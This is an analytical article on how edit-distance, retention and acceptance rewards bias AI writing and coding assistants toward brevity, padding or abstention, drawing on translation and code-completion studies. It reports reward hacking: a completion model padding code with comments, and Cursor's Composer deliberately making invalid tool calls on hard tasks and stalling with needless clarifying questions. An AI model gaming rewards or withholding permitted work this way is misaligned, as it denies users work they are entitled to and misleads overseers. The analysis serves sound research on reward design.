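A short draft can score higher on retention rate, the share of its tokens that the user keeps, while a longer one scores higher on the number of tokens kept. Adding a token raises the expected retention rate only if the token's chance of surviving is above the draft's current rate. A model that maximised only retention rate would therefore write only the tokens it was most sure the user would keep. Maximising the number of kept tokens instead favours long outputs, because any token with some chance of surviving raises the expected count and deleted tokens don't lower it.

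Subtracting deleted tokens from kept tokens avoids both extremes and is closely related to edit distance. If the user would arrive at the same final version whatever the draft, the edit distance, counting only insertions and deletions, equals the length of that version minus (kept tokens − deleted tokens). Minimising this distance therefore maximises kept minus deleted tokens, which explains why the threshold is one half.

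Dividing the distance by the length of the draft rewards padding. Ten edits in a 50-token draft give a normalised distance of 0.20. If the model adds 150 tokens of harmless padding and the user leaves them in, the same ten edits give 0.05. The padding still lowers the normalised distance if the user deletes fewer than 30 of the 150 tokens, or 20%. This limit equals the normalised distance of the draft before padding, so a worse draft can benefit from padding even when the user deletes a larger share of it.

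Other divisors don't remove the problem. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives the same figures here, because the draft is at least as long as the kept version. Dividing by the length of the kept version lowers the limit only slightly, to 25 deleted tokens, because padding that the user keeps also lengthens that version.

The patch reward in *SWE-RL* is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the model's patch and the developer's. With the developer's patch fixed, adding a character raises the expected reward if that character's chance of matching is more than half the current reward. Extra text is therefore penalised less when the patch scores badly. An added character needs more than a 40% chance of matching to help a patch that scores 0.8, but only more than a 10% chance to help one that scores 0.2.

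### Translation systems tuned on edit distance

The most direct evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have tuned systems on an edit distance and measured the length of the resulting output. *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training* (He and Way, 2009) used statistical systems, which score candidate translations by a weighted sum of features. Minimum error rate training adjusts the weights so that the highest-scoring translations do well on a chosen metric.

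The comparison covers three metrics. TER is the edit distance with shifts that Snover and colleagues proposed. BLEU measures the share of the output's short word sequences that also occur in a reference translation, and penalises short output. METEOR matches individual words and considers how much of the reference the output covers. The table gives output length as a percentage of reference length.

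| System tuned on | English to French | French to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 99% | 100% | 102% |
| METEOR | 96% | 109% | 121% |
| TER | 89% | 93% | 77% |

Tuning on TER produced the shortest output in all three cases. The effect was by far the largest for Chinese, where each sentence had several references instead of one. This may be because TER scores each output against whichever reference needs the fewest edits, so a short output can benefit from the shortest reference.

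Shorter output didn't always mean fewer edits. On the French-to-English test set, tuning on TER, which measures edit distance, shortened the translations by 7% but didn't reduce the editing they needed. The edit rate was 52.55% for the system tuned on TER and 52.52% for the one tuned on BLEU.

He and Way illustrate the bias with the reference "The house is small". The output "That is a small house" has a TER of 0.75, because turning it into the four-word reference takes a shift, a substitution and a deletion. The output "The house" needs only two insertions, so it scores 0.5, which is lower and therefore better, even though it doesn't say that the house is small. They add that this matters less when researchers use TER only to evaluate systems, because the systems are then not optimised for it.

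Way's later explanation for the preference was that the more words a system produces, the more edits its output will typically need. That can't be the whole explanation, because missing words also need edits, in the form of insertions. The house example suggests that sensible words can add edits when they don't match the reference. In the longer output, "a" has no counterpart in the reference and "house" is in the wrong place. When the reference comes from another translator, even good words often have no match in it, so r is high and the incentive to leave words out is stronger.

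A user who received "That is a small house" would probably leave it unchanged, making its distance zero, so the pressure towards brevity may be weaker when the distance comes from users' own edits. But comparison with a complete fixed reference counts every omission as an edit, and the tuned translation systems still became terse. Users who overlook omissions would push a model further towards brevity.

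In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) asked online workers which translations they preferred for 200 sentences in each language pair. For Chinese to English, the workers preferred the system tuned on BLEU in 57.5% of cases over one tuned on TERp, an extension of TER that recognises synonyms and paraphrases. For Arabic to English, there was no real difference. The paper doesn't report output lengths, so brevity may not explain the Chinese result. The Arabic result suggests that tuning on an edit distance doesn't always make translations noticeably worse.

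### The same model with a different formula

Other metrics have length preferences too, and changing one number in the formula can reverse them. Müller and Sennrich (2021) showed this in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. Their translation model generated 100 candidates for each sentence, and a program selected the one most similar, on average, to all the others. They varied only the measure of similarity.

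One of these measures, chrF, compares short runs of characters. It combines precision, the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the other text, with recall, the share of the other text's runs that also occur in the candidate. The parameter β sets how much recall counts. Precision resembles the retention rate because it ignores whatever the candidate leaves out, whereas recall falls when the candidate omits text.

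When the measure favoured precision (β = 0.5), the selected translations averaged between 84% and 96% of the reference length across four language pairs. When it favoured recall (β = 2), they averaged between 99% and 105%. When the researchers made the measure symmetric, favouring neither, the translations were still 3% to 9% shorter than the references. They didn't test an edit distance, but their experiment isolates the effect of the formula better than the tuning experiments do, because they used every version of the measure to select from the same model's output.

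A metric can also favour long outputs. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (2015) reports that a system tuned on a metric called BEER wrote translations about 15% longer than the references. Automatically adjusting the metric's weights brought the length down to 99.7% of the references and raised the BLEU score from 16.4 to 18.0. The original metric scored these translations lower than the long ones (9.8 compared with 10.2), so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the improvement.

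### Short suggestions and padded ones

Results from assistants are less direct, because their developers mostly optimised something other than edit distance.

Acceptance rate favours short suggestions. If each token has a 95% chance of being right and the user accepts a suggestion only when every token is right, the user accepts 77% of five-token suggestions and 36% of 20-token ones. The longer suggestions still supply more accepted tokens on average, 7.2 per suggestion compared with 3.9.

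*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) used a model of programmers' behaviour to predict which of several code suggestions of different lengths they would be most likely to accept. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites Mozannar and colleagues for the finding that optimising acceptance rate leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. Predictions of what programmers would accept are weaker evidence than a trial in which a company trains on acceptance and observes the results.

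GitHub has the same concern about its own product, but it doesn't publish figures to show that Copilot's suggestions became shorter.

When GitHub trained its newer completion model with reinforcement learning, an early version wrote completions that were too long rather than too short, padding them with comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, and added "comment guardrails" that penalise unnecessary commentary.

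GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward the model was exploiting, and it doesn't mention edit distance. A reward that counted retained characters could have produced this behaviour. A comment can't break the program, so a programmer has little reason to delete it, and every character kept raises the count. But a reward based on another model's judgement of helpfulness could have produced it too.

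The repetition that Misra and colleagues had to trim is another case of excess length. It affected both the models trained on preferences alone and those trained on preferences plus imitation, at every setting they tried, and tended to continue up to the 1,000-token limit. They cut off any output once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters, and applied this rule to every method to keep the comparison fair.

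The training never used edit distance, so edit distance didn't cause this repetition. The preference objective compares the user's version with the old draft and never scores the text the new model writes. A model can therefore learn to prefer the edited version without learning when to stop. Training on edit distance would usually discourage repetition, since the user would have to delete it. For example, if a 300-token draft needs 60 edits and the model adds 700 tokens of repetition that the user deletes, the distance divided by draft length rises from 0.20 to 0.76.

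Very bad drafts are an exception. If the edit distance already exceeds the draft's length, adding text that the user deletes lowers the normalised distance. For instance, 54 edits to a 50-token draft give 1.08, which was also the preference-trained model's average on summaries from the strong user's log. Adding another 50 useless tokens, all of which the user deletes, improves the score to 1.04, even though the user does nearly twice as much editing.

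### Controlling length

A developer who knows which way a formula leans can add something that pushes the other way. BLEU already does this. Its core is a share of the output, so by itself it would favour very short translations, as Cer and colleagues point out. To prevent this, BLEU multiplies the score of any output shorter than the reference by

```
e^(1 − reference length / output length)
```

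An output 90% as long as the reference loses about 11% of its score, and one 77% as long loses about 26%. A retention rate could use the same length penalty, but the choice of reference length matters. If the model writes 60 words where 100 were needed and the user sends them unchanged, the final version also has 60 words, so the draft gets no penalty. The target length would have to come from elsewhere, such as similar emails the user wrote without help.

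Another option is to add a bonus for every word. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) tuned such a bonus for systems whose translations were too short. The bonus brought the output to roughly the length of the references for every language pair, and METEOR scores improved over the best baselines. In the earlier calculation with only insertions and deletions, a bonus of b edits per token lowers the threshold from 1/2 to (1 − b)/2. But a bonus also rewards padding, so it needs tuning against text of the right length.

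He and Way instead tuned on BLEU but rejected any change of weights that made TER worse. For French to English, this gave an edit rate of 51.4%, lower than tuning on TER alone, and the output was 101% as long as the reference. For Chinese to English, however, the edit rate was worse than when they tuned on BLEU without this constraint.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses the ratio of completed code as its main metric for code completion. This is the number of symbols inserted by completions divided by the total number written. If the assistant suggests less, the programmer types more and the ratio falls, so the metric penalises omissions. It can still reward long suggestions that programmers accept and later prune, because it doesn't subtract deleted symbols. The paper also tracks how often programmers accept suggestions and how often they explicitly cancel them, for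 example by pressing Escape, which gives some protection against suggestions that get in the way.

A system can also weigh useful text against useless text before it shows anything. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) compares the possible stopping points in a suggestion against different things the programmer might intend to write, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. It achieved a better balance of correct and incorrect characters than simpler rules for choosing the length. This is similar to scoring a suggestion by the number of kept tokens minus a penalty for deleted ones. If the penalty for a deleted token equals the reward for a kept one, adding a token raises the expected score when its chance of surviving exceeds one half. If the penalty is twice the reward, the threshold is two thirds.

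If trainers use a model to predict edit distance, its predictions may add a length bias of their own. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that rate translations without a reference. They joined up to five consecutive passages, which they treated as error-free because professional translators had polished them. All six models rated the five-passage texts lower than the single passages in every language pair.

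For one of these models, MetricX-24, the researchers traced the bias to training data with too few long, error-free examples. A log of user edits could easily have too few long, unedited drafts, since a long draft gives the user more opportunities to change something. Normalising for length during training largely corrected MetricX-24's bias, and might do the same for a model trained on user edits.

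Using a language model as the judge, instead of a model trained on ratings, may reverse the bias rather than remove it. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer translations that professional annotators had rated as equally good. Models trained on ratings tended to favour the shorter one. Two small language models used as judges had almost no preference, but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer translation nearly 60% of the time.

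The most direct way to penalise omissions is to give insertions a higher weight than deletions. This also makes sense as a measure of effort, because writing a missing sentence takes longer than deleting an unnecessary one. If an insertion costs a and a deletion costs 1, and there are no replacements, including a token pays when

```
p > 1 / (1 + a × s)
```

If users fill one gap in four, setting a to 4 brings the threshold back down from 0.8 to 0.5. But if users never fill a particular kind of gap, no value of a will help, because there are no insertions to multiply.

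To choose a weight, the developer needs an estimate of s, but a log of finished texts doesn't record the omissions that nobody repaired. Comparing drafts for similar requests can give a rough estimate. If 80% of users keep a sentence about the new meeting room when the draft includes it, but only 20% write one when it doesn't, then s is about 0.25. This assumes that both groups needed the sentence equally often and that the users who kept it wanted it.

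## Does the signal teach a model to avoid risky changes?

A model can also avoid corrections by changing nothing. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make an online shop retry failed payments. If the agent writes the code, the programmer may rewrite or revert it. If the agent instead asks how many retries the programmer wants, there is no code to edit, so a reward computed from edits gives no penalty.

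Abstention, where the model produces no edit or suggestion, is a separate problem from brevity because it leaves no draft to compare with the version the user kept. Retention rate and distance divided by draft length would both require dividing by zero, so the developer has to choose a score for these cases or leave them out of the training data.

Edit distance can penalize a model for abstaining. If an email assistant returned a blank page, the user would have to write the whole message, and plain edit distance would count every word as an insertion. But when a coding agent ends its turn with a question instead of an edit, and the user then writes the code by hand, the agent's log may not record that work.

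### When acting pays

Suppose a change that the user keeps earns g, a change that the user rejects costs l, and doing nothing earns 0. If the user keeps the change with probability p, acting has an expected reward of

```
p × g − (1 − p) × l
```

which is positive when

```
p > l / (g + l)
```

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits this rule to Chow (1970). The threshold depends only on the ratio of l to g, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

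| Reward if kept | Reward if rejected | Reward for doing nothing | Acting pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 82% |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | never |

The last row has no gain term, so a change that the user is certain to keep scores the same as making no change. If the user might not keep it, abstaining is better. Edit cost alone is a reward of this kind if abstaining has no penalty.

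*When to Show a Suggestion?* derives a similar threshold from the programmer's time. Showing a code suggestion saves time on average when the chance of acceptance exceeds

```
(time to check it + time spent waiting for it)
/ (time to write the code by hand − time to fix an accepted suggestion)
```

If checking takes 5 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing by hand takes 30 and fixing takes 6, the threshold is (5 + 1)/(30 − 6), or 25%. In practice, these times are hard to predict. *When to Show a Suggestion?* used the chance of acceptance alone because its best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation.

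### Cursor's reward for autocomplete

After each keystroke or cursor movement, Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, predicts what the programmer will do next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) uses a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, as listed in the first row of the table. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is p − 0.25, so a model that maximises expected reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

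These values are illustrative. According to Jain, Cursor's real reward is "more complicated" and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more. The post doesn't give that formula, so the threshold Cursor uses isn't public. The example also rewards acceptance, regardless of whether the code survives later editing.

Compared with the old Tab model, the new one made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and programmers typed about as much with each model, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). In that case, the new model reduced rejected suggestions without reducing accepted ones, as abstention should.

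A higher acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that an assistant is more useful. *When to Show a Suggestion?* used past data from 535 programmers to test a filter that hides suggestions they would probably reject. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. These figures imply that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38% (the paper calculates 45.6% but describes this as a likely overestimate). The filter would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers had accepted. Whether it would help overall depends on how much time the hidden suggestions would have saved.

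### Composer's two ways of avoiding bad rewards

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended live training from Tab to Composer. They used live training because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. In each five-hour cycle of deployment and retraining, the editor collects users' responses over billions of tokens of interaction. Before releasing the updated model, Cursor checks it for significant regressions, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

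Jackson and colleagues report that Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards in this loop.

Agents read files and run programs through structured commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward.

This worked only on hard tasks. To see why, suppose with made-up numbers that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example effectively earns 0 because it has no effect. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so breaking the call is better. If the chance is 80%, the attempt earns 0.6 on average and breaking the call is worse. Discarded examples can't directly teach the model anything, but training makes failed attempts less probable, and some of that probability can move to broken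 calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a real attempt is better even with a 20% chance of success, since it earns −0.6 on average.

The other way Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what the post calls a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Editing rates would have kept falling steeply if the team hadn't noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise them.

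Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk or the change. A reward with no gain term would fit their account, but so would one that scores each edit against the average edit. Suppose Composer receives five equally common kinds of request, and users would keep its edits 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. The average is 70%. If asking a question scores the same as an average edit, the model learns to ask on the 60% and 50% requests. The average of the remaining edits is then 80%, so the model starts asking on the 70% requests too. This continues until it edits only on the 90% requests. With a fixed threshold, the decline would have stopped once the model no longer made edits below it.

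All of this comes from Cursor's report on its own product. Nobody outside the company can calculate the reward, and "part of" could mean most of it or very little. The report is still useful evidence because it describes a system with real users and companies have little reason to invent failures like these.

The post argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get things done and object when a model doesn't help. In the case of the questions, the reward didn't truly capture what users want, so a higher reward didn't mean a better model. The team noticed because it was also tracking the editing rate, which was not part of the reward.

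Withholding risky edits could also explain the higher persistence rate in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose users keep 80 of every 100 edits. If the model withholds six edits that each had an even chance of surviving, users keep 77 of the remaining 94, and the persistence rate rises to 81.9%. That is a relative increase of 2.4%, slightly more than the 2.28% Cursor reports, although no edit has improved. Users also sent fewer dissatisfied messages, which is some evidence against this explanation. Publishing the editing rate for both groups would help settle the question.

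### Sliding past the threshold

Even with a gain term and a sensible threshold, a model may still abstain too much. The evidence comes from question answering, where a model can reply "I don't know" and a program can check the answers it does give.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. They gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and varied only the penalty. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%.

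With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. A developer who checked the first model only at step 80 could easily have concluded that it had collapsed too.

They also trained a larger model on mathematics problems. Raising the penalty from zero to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstention rose from almost nothing to 34.4%. Correct answers therefore fell from about 89% to about 63%, so the model gave up roughly three correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, but it would be a bad trade for a code suggestion that the user can dismiss with a keystroke.

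Che and colleagues explain how training can push a model past the threshold until it abstains on every task. Suppose a kept change scores 1 and a rejected one scores −3, so the threshold is a 75% chance of success. The model has a 90% chance of success on half of all tasks and a 30% chance on the other half.

| What the model does | Average reward per task |
|---|---|
| Attempts everything | −0.6 |
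| Abstains on everything | 0 |
| Attempts only the tasks with a 90% chance | 0.3 |

A model that starts by attempting every task gets a negative reward on average, so it learns to abstain. If it can't easily tell the two kinds of task apart, training pushes it towards abstaining on both. The average reward rises from −0.6 to 0, which looks like progress on a chart, even though the model has stopped doing work it was good at.

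A model that has learned to avoid a task is slow to start attempting it again. If it attempts the task with probability a, the training signal on whether to attempt it is proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.01 when a is 1%. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model shrinks by the same factor, so it does little to speed recovery.

The method for comparing attempts can also move the threshold. Some algorithms subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. If a group of 16 contains one wrong answer and 15 abstentions, the wrong answer gets a score of −3.9 whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5, because the division cancels out the size of the penalty. When attempts are rare, the model therefore learns a threshold of 50% instead of the 82% the developer intended. Cursor's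 *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaving out this division for a related reason, but in simulated environments rather than the live loop.

Che and colleagues proved their results for simplified models, and their main theorem does not cover ordinary language models. In their live tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. We cannot conclude that the same thing happened to Composer, but the theory would predict a steep fall in editing.

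One recommendation is to make the model answer every time and report how confident it is, then let software decide whether to show the answer. A coding assistant could do the same by always drafting the edit and estimating the chance that the user will keep it. This is harder in live use than in mathematics, where a program can check hidden answers. Users can't react to edits they never see, so the assistant would have to show some low-confidence edits anyway to find out whether its estimates were right.

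### Is a lower editing rate a fault?

Sometimes a model should edit less. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports along with code in which the bugs were already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, although the agents could add tests or comments. Five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

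The researchers then tried a prompt that told the agent to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if the bug was gone. They also tested the opposite situation, where the code still needed work, using 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix.

| | Left fixed code alone (right) | Left faulty code alone (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with the new prompt | 80.5% | 81.3% |
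| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with the new prompt | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The prompt made the agents more passive with both faulty and fixed code. They left the faulty code alone slightly more often, though the faulty set contained harder bugs. We can therefore infer almost nothing about an agent's judgement from its editing rate alone.

The agent's earlier actions were more informative. When Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone, it had checked the project's history in 64% of cases and reproduced the bug before editing in 49%. When it made unnecessary changes, the figures were 31% and 30%. Knowing that the bug was gone wasn't enough, and the agent also had to be told that making no change was acceptable. A prompt that asked it only to reproduce the bug led it to recognise the fix about as often as the new prompt did (79.5% and 81.0%), but it then left the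 code alone in only 65.5% of cases.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that this bias towards action comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. Composer's reward instead discouraged changes. An agent probably needs training both on tasks that require a change and on tasks that don't. Cursor tests for both, with one evaluation of how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests and another of whether it avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question.

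Small changes raise the same difficulty. A user who reports a rounding error may want only one corrected line, and a small patch is easier to review. But suppose the same error occurs in three places. Correcting only the reported one might have a 95% chance of being kept, while replacing all three with a shared function might have a 70% chance. With the rewards from Cursor's Tab example, the expected reward is 0.70 for the small fix and 0.45 for the thorough one. If the thorough fix is worth three times as much to the user and the reward for keeping it is tripled to match, its expected reward rises to 1.50. A fixed reward for every kept change favours small, safe changes because it ignores how much each change is worth.

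### Telling prudence from evasion

A developer can't tell from a log of edits alone whether a model that declined to edit was being prudent or evasive. The developer also needs to know what happened next. In the payments example, if the programmer answers "three retries" and keeps the resulting code, the agent's question was probably useful. If the programmer replies that the number is already in the settings file, or repeats the request, the agent was probably stalling.

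Several kinds of data would help:

- Whether the user ended up with working code, and how many messages it took. This puts a cost on needless questions without penalising good ones.
- Whether the user's answer affected the code. If the agent would have written the same thing whatever the answer, it had no reason to ask.
- How editing rates change on requests that are clear but difficult. Asking the user helps when information is missing, but it doesn't make a hard algorithm easier. A prudent model asks more on ambiguous requests, whereas an evasive one also asks more on hard ones.

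The strongest evidence would come from an experiment in which the model makes an easily undone edit in a small random share of the cases where it would have asked a question. If users keep most of those edits, the model is asking too often. Follow-up messages alone are weaker evidence, because users who are tired of questions may leave.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) also changes the reward for abstaining. It gives a model 0.3 for declining a question that has no answer and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing, and it penalises the model for refusing a question it could have answered. This kind of reward would suit clarifying questions well, but someone must work out in advance which requests are incomplete.

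*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns agents that search for information, instead estimates what share of each batch of questions the agent should refuse. If the agent should be able to answer 70% of a batch, the expected refusal rate is 30%. The reward for refusing is lowered when the actual rate is too far from this estimate. This could stop the agent from gradually coming to refuse every question, but it controls how often the agent refuses and can't by itself ensure that it refuses the right questions.

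### Safe, bland prose

A writing assistant can rarely abstain, because the user has asked for a text. It can instead write something so vague that nobody needs to correct it. The email experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Misra and colleagues can't show whether training on edits makes drafts vaguer, because both teams judged drafts mainly by how much a simulated user changed them. Less editing could mean that the drafts had become more accurate or that they contained less to object to.

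A rough calculation suggests when the signal would teach a model to avoid risk. Suppose a customer asks for a delivery date, and the assistant has a 60% chance of guessing the right one. It can write "We'll deliver on 14 March" or "We'll deliver as soon as we can". If the date is wrong, the user always changes one word, so the specific sentence needs 0.4 word edits on average. Replacing the vague ending with the correct date takes five word edits, so the vague sentence has a lower expected edit distance only if fewer than 8% of users replace it.

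If the reward depends only on whether the user sent the draft unchanged, the specific sentence earns it 60% of the time, and the vague one does better whenever fewer than 40% of users replace it. Edit distance favours vagueness much less here because a small correction lowers the reward only slightly.

Edit distance doesn't protect things users enjoy but wouldn't add themselves, such as a joke, an unusual comparison or a frank opinion, because the model isn't penalized for omissions that users don't repair. A model trained on many users' edits could gradually lose all of these, even when most of its users liked them.

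## Does edit distance track effort and quality?

Suppose a user reads a draft email carefully and changes twelve words before sending it. That number could measure the work of editing, how useful the draft was, or how much of it was wrong, and these often don't match. For example, a draft with one wrong date is useful and takes seconds to fix, but it is still wrong. If the tone is too stiff, a draft may take ten minutes to rewrite even though every fact is right.

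### Time, keystrokes and thought

Translation researchers have studied the work of editing most closely. *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* (Koponen, 2012) uses the three types of effort that Krings proposed in 2001. Temporal effort is the time a post-editor spends, technical effort is the typing, cutting and pasting, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find errors and decide how to correct them. Krings regarded temporal effort as a combination of the other two, with cognitive effort as the decisive part. Edit distance can at best measure only technical effort directly, so its value as a measure of overall effort depends on how closely it tracks temporal and cognitive effort.

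Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, tested this on 1,047 English-to-Spanish machine translations, most about a sentence long. Five professional translators each corrected all of them in a program that recorded keystrokes and time. The researchers checked how well several measures ranked the translations by editing time per word. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure orders the translations as editing time does, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

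| Measure | Rank correlation with editing time per word |
|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 |
| HTER (edit rate against the translator's own correction) | 0.69 |
| People's ratings of whether the meaning is right | 0.52 |
| TER (edit rate against an independent translation) | 0.30 |

For individual translators, the correlation between HTER and editing time ranged from 0.58 to 0.71. This is good evidence that edit distance tracks editing time when it is measured against the corrected version of the same draft, and tracks it much less closely when measured against someone else's text. Ratings of meaning, which some researchers had argued are more reliable than HTER, are clearly not more reliable for predicting editing time, though they may still be the better measure of whether a translation is accurate.

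Translators also differed in speed. One changed slightly less than another (an average HTER of 0.25 compared with 0.27) but took about 50% longer per word. So a developer can't assume that two users with the same average edit distance did the same amount of work.

Still, one person's edits are a fair indication of how long other people would take. When Scarton and colleagues compared each translator's HTER with the average time of the other four, the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.62. Using the translator's own time instead gave 0.58 to 0.63, only slightly higher for most translators. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to train one model on many users' edits and has no record of how long the edits took.

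Koponen studied sentences where the amount of editing didn't match the apparent effort. Three professional translators had rated machine translations from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing needed). Koponen took 37 sentences that were rated 2.5 or lower but had needed little editing, and compared them with 37 that had similar edit rates but were rated 4 or higher.

| | Looked hard to edit | Looked easy to edit |
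|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 40 | 19 |
| Tokens edited | 23% | 21% |
| Tokens moved | 24% | 15% |

Editors had changed about the same share of both groups, but the sentences that looked hard were twice as long and had more words in the wrong place. The ratings fell as sentences got longer (a correlation of −0.51) and as more words had to move two or more places (−0.53). The ratings did not correlate significantly with how many words the editor had replaced, inserted or deleted. Koponen suggests that length alone can make it hard to see what needs changing in a sentence.

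In another set of 70 sentences, all heavily edited, those with more corrections to the form of a word, such as a wrong verb ending, tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.36). Koponen chose all these sentences because they were extreme, so the correlations don't show how often edit distance and perceived effort disagree. The raters were also predicting how much editing a sentence would need, so their ratings don't measure how much thought the editing took.

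The kind of error matters most when a new model improves more on some errors than on others. Koponen describes Temnikova's (2010) ranking of errors by how hard they are to correct, with wrong word forms at the easy end and word order at the hard end. Way reports a comparison of 600 sentences in which a neural translation system needed about a quarter fewer edits than the best older statistical system and made half as many word-order errors. If Temnikova's ranking is right, the number of edits understates how much thinking the neural system saved editors.

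Edit distance also leaves out the time people spend reading text they don't change. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), reviewers checked a mix of translations that other people had already corrected and some uncorrected machine output. They spent much longer on the uncorrected output than on the corrected version of it, yet they changed the uncorrected output less than they changed some of the corrected translations. Most of the extra time presumably went on reading and deciding. Similarly, if a user spends five minutes checking a long report and then sends it unchanged, the edit distance is zero.

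### Moving a paragraph

The translators in these studies mostly worked on one sentence at a time, but users of a writing assistant can rearrange whole emails. This takes very little effort but can produce a large Levenshtein distance. TER deals with this by counting a shift as one edit. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, instead propose an edit distance based on a file compression method.

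The method, LZ77, reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest run of characters that has already occurred, or a single character if that character is new. To compare a draft with the kept version, a program counts the phrases in the draft alone, then counts them again with the kept version added after a separator:

```
distance = phrases(draft + separator + kept version) − phrases(draft)
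```

This is roughly the number of pieces it takes to assemble the kept version from the draft and any new text. Suppose the draft is `abcdefgh`, where each letter could stand for a sentence. (The separator always adds one to the compression distance, so the table leaves it out.)

| What the user did | Kept version | Levenshtein distance | Compression distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `abcdefgh` | 0 | 1 |
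| Swapped the two halves | `efghabcd` | 8 | 2 |
| Deleted the second half | `abcd` | 4 | 1 |
| Typed two new letters in the middle | `abcdxyefgh` | 2 | 4 |

Levenshtein distance makes swapping the halves the largest of the three edits and typing the smallest. Under compression distance, typing is the largest and swapping is half as large. Compression distance is closer to the work a person does, because cutting and pasting takes the same few actions whether the passage has four letters or four hundred. Finding the minimum number of such operations would take far too long on real texts, so compression distance approximates it. The result can be up to four times too high, but computing it takes time proportional to the length of the text.

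To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 accounting questions in French. Four accountants then each corrected all 200 answers, with an expert's text on each question to refer to, which gave 800 edits with recorded times. The table shows the absolute value of each measure's correlation with editing time. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts.

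| Measure | Compared with the draft | Compared with the draft plus the expert's text |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Compression distance was barely better than Levenshtein distance when each compared the final version with the draft alone. The researchers then added the expert's text to the draft, because the accountants could copy from it. Compression distance treats a copied passage as one piece. Levenshtein distance counts most of the added text as deletions, so its score in the right-hand column isn't a fair result. The fairest comparison is probably 0.81 with 0.68. To benefit from adding source text, a developer would need a log of whatever the user pasted from, such as last month's email or a web page.

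Devatine and Abraham also tried the measures on the translations that Scarton and colleagues had collected, where compression distance and Levenshtein distance both had an average correlation of 0.64 with editing time. The researchers point out that the translators' program didn't directly support moving blocks of text. As the sole predictor of editing time, compression distance explained 63% of the variation for the accounting answers, and Levenshtein distance explained 33%. For the translations, compression distance explained 22% and Levenshtein distance 29%. So compression distance is better when people cut and paste, but there is little reason to prefer it otherwise.

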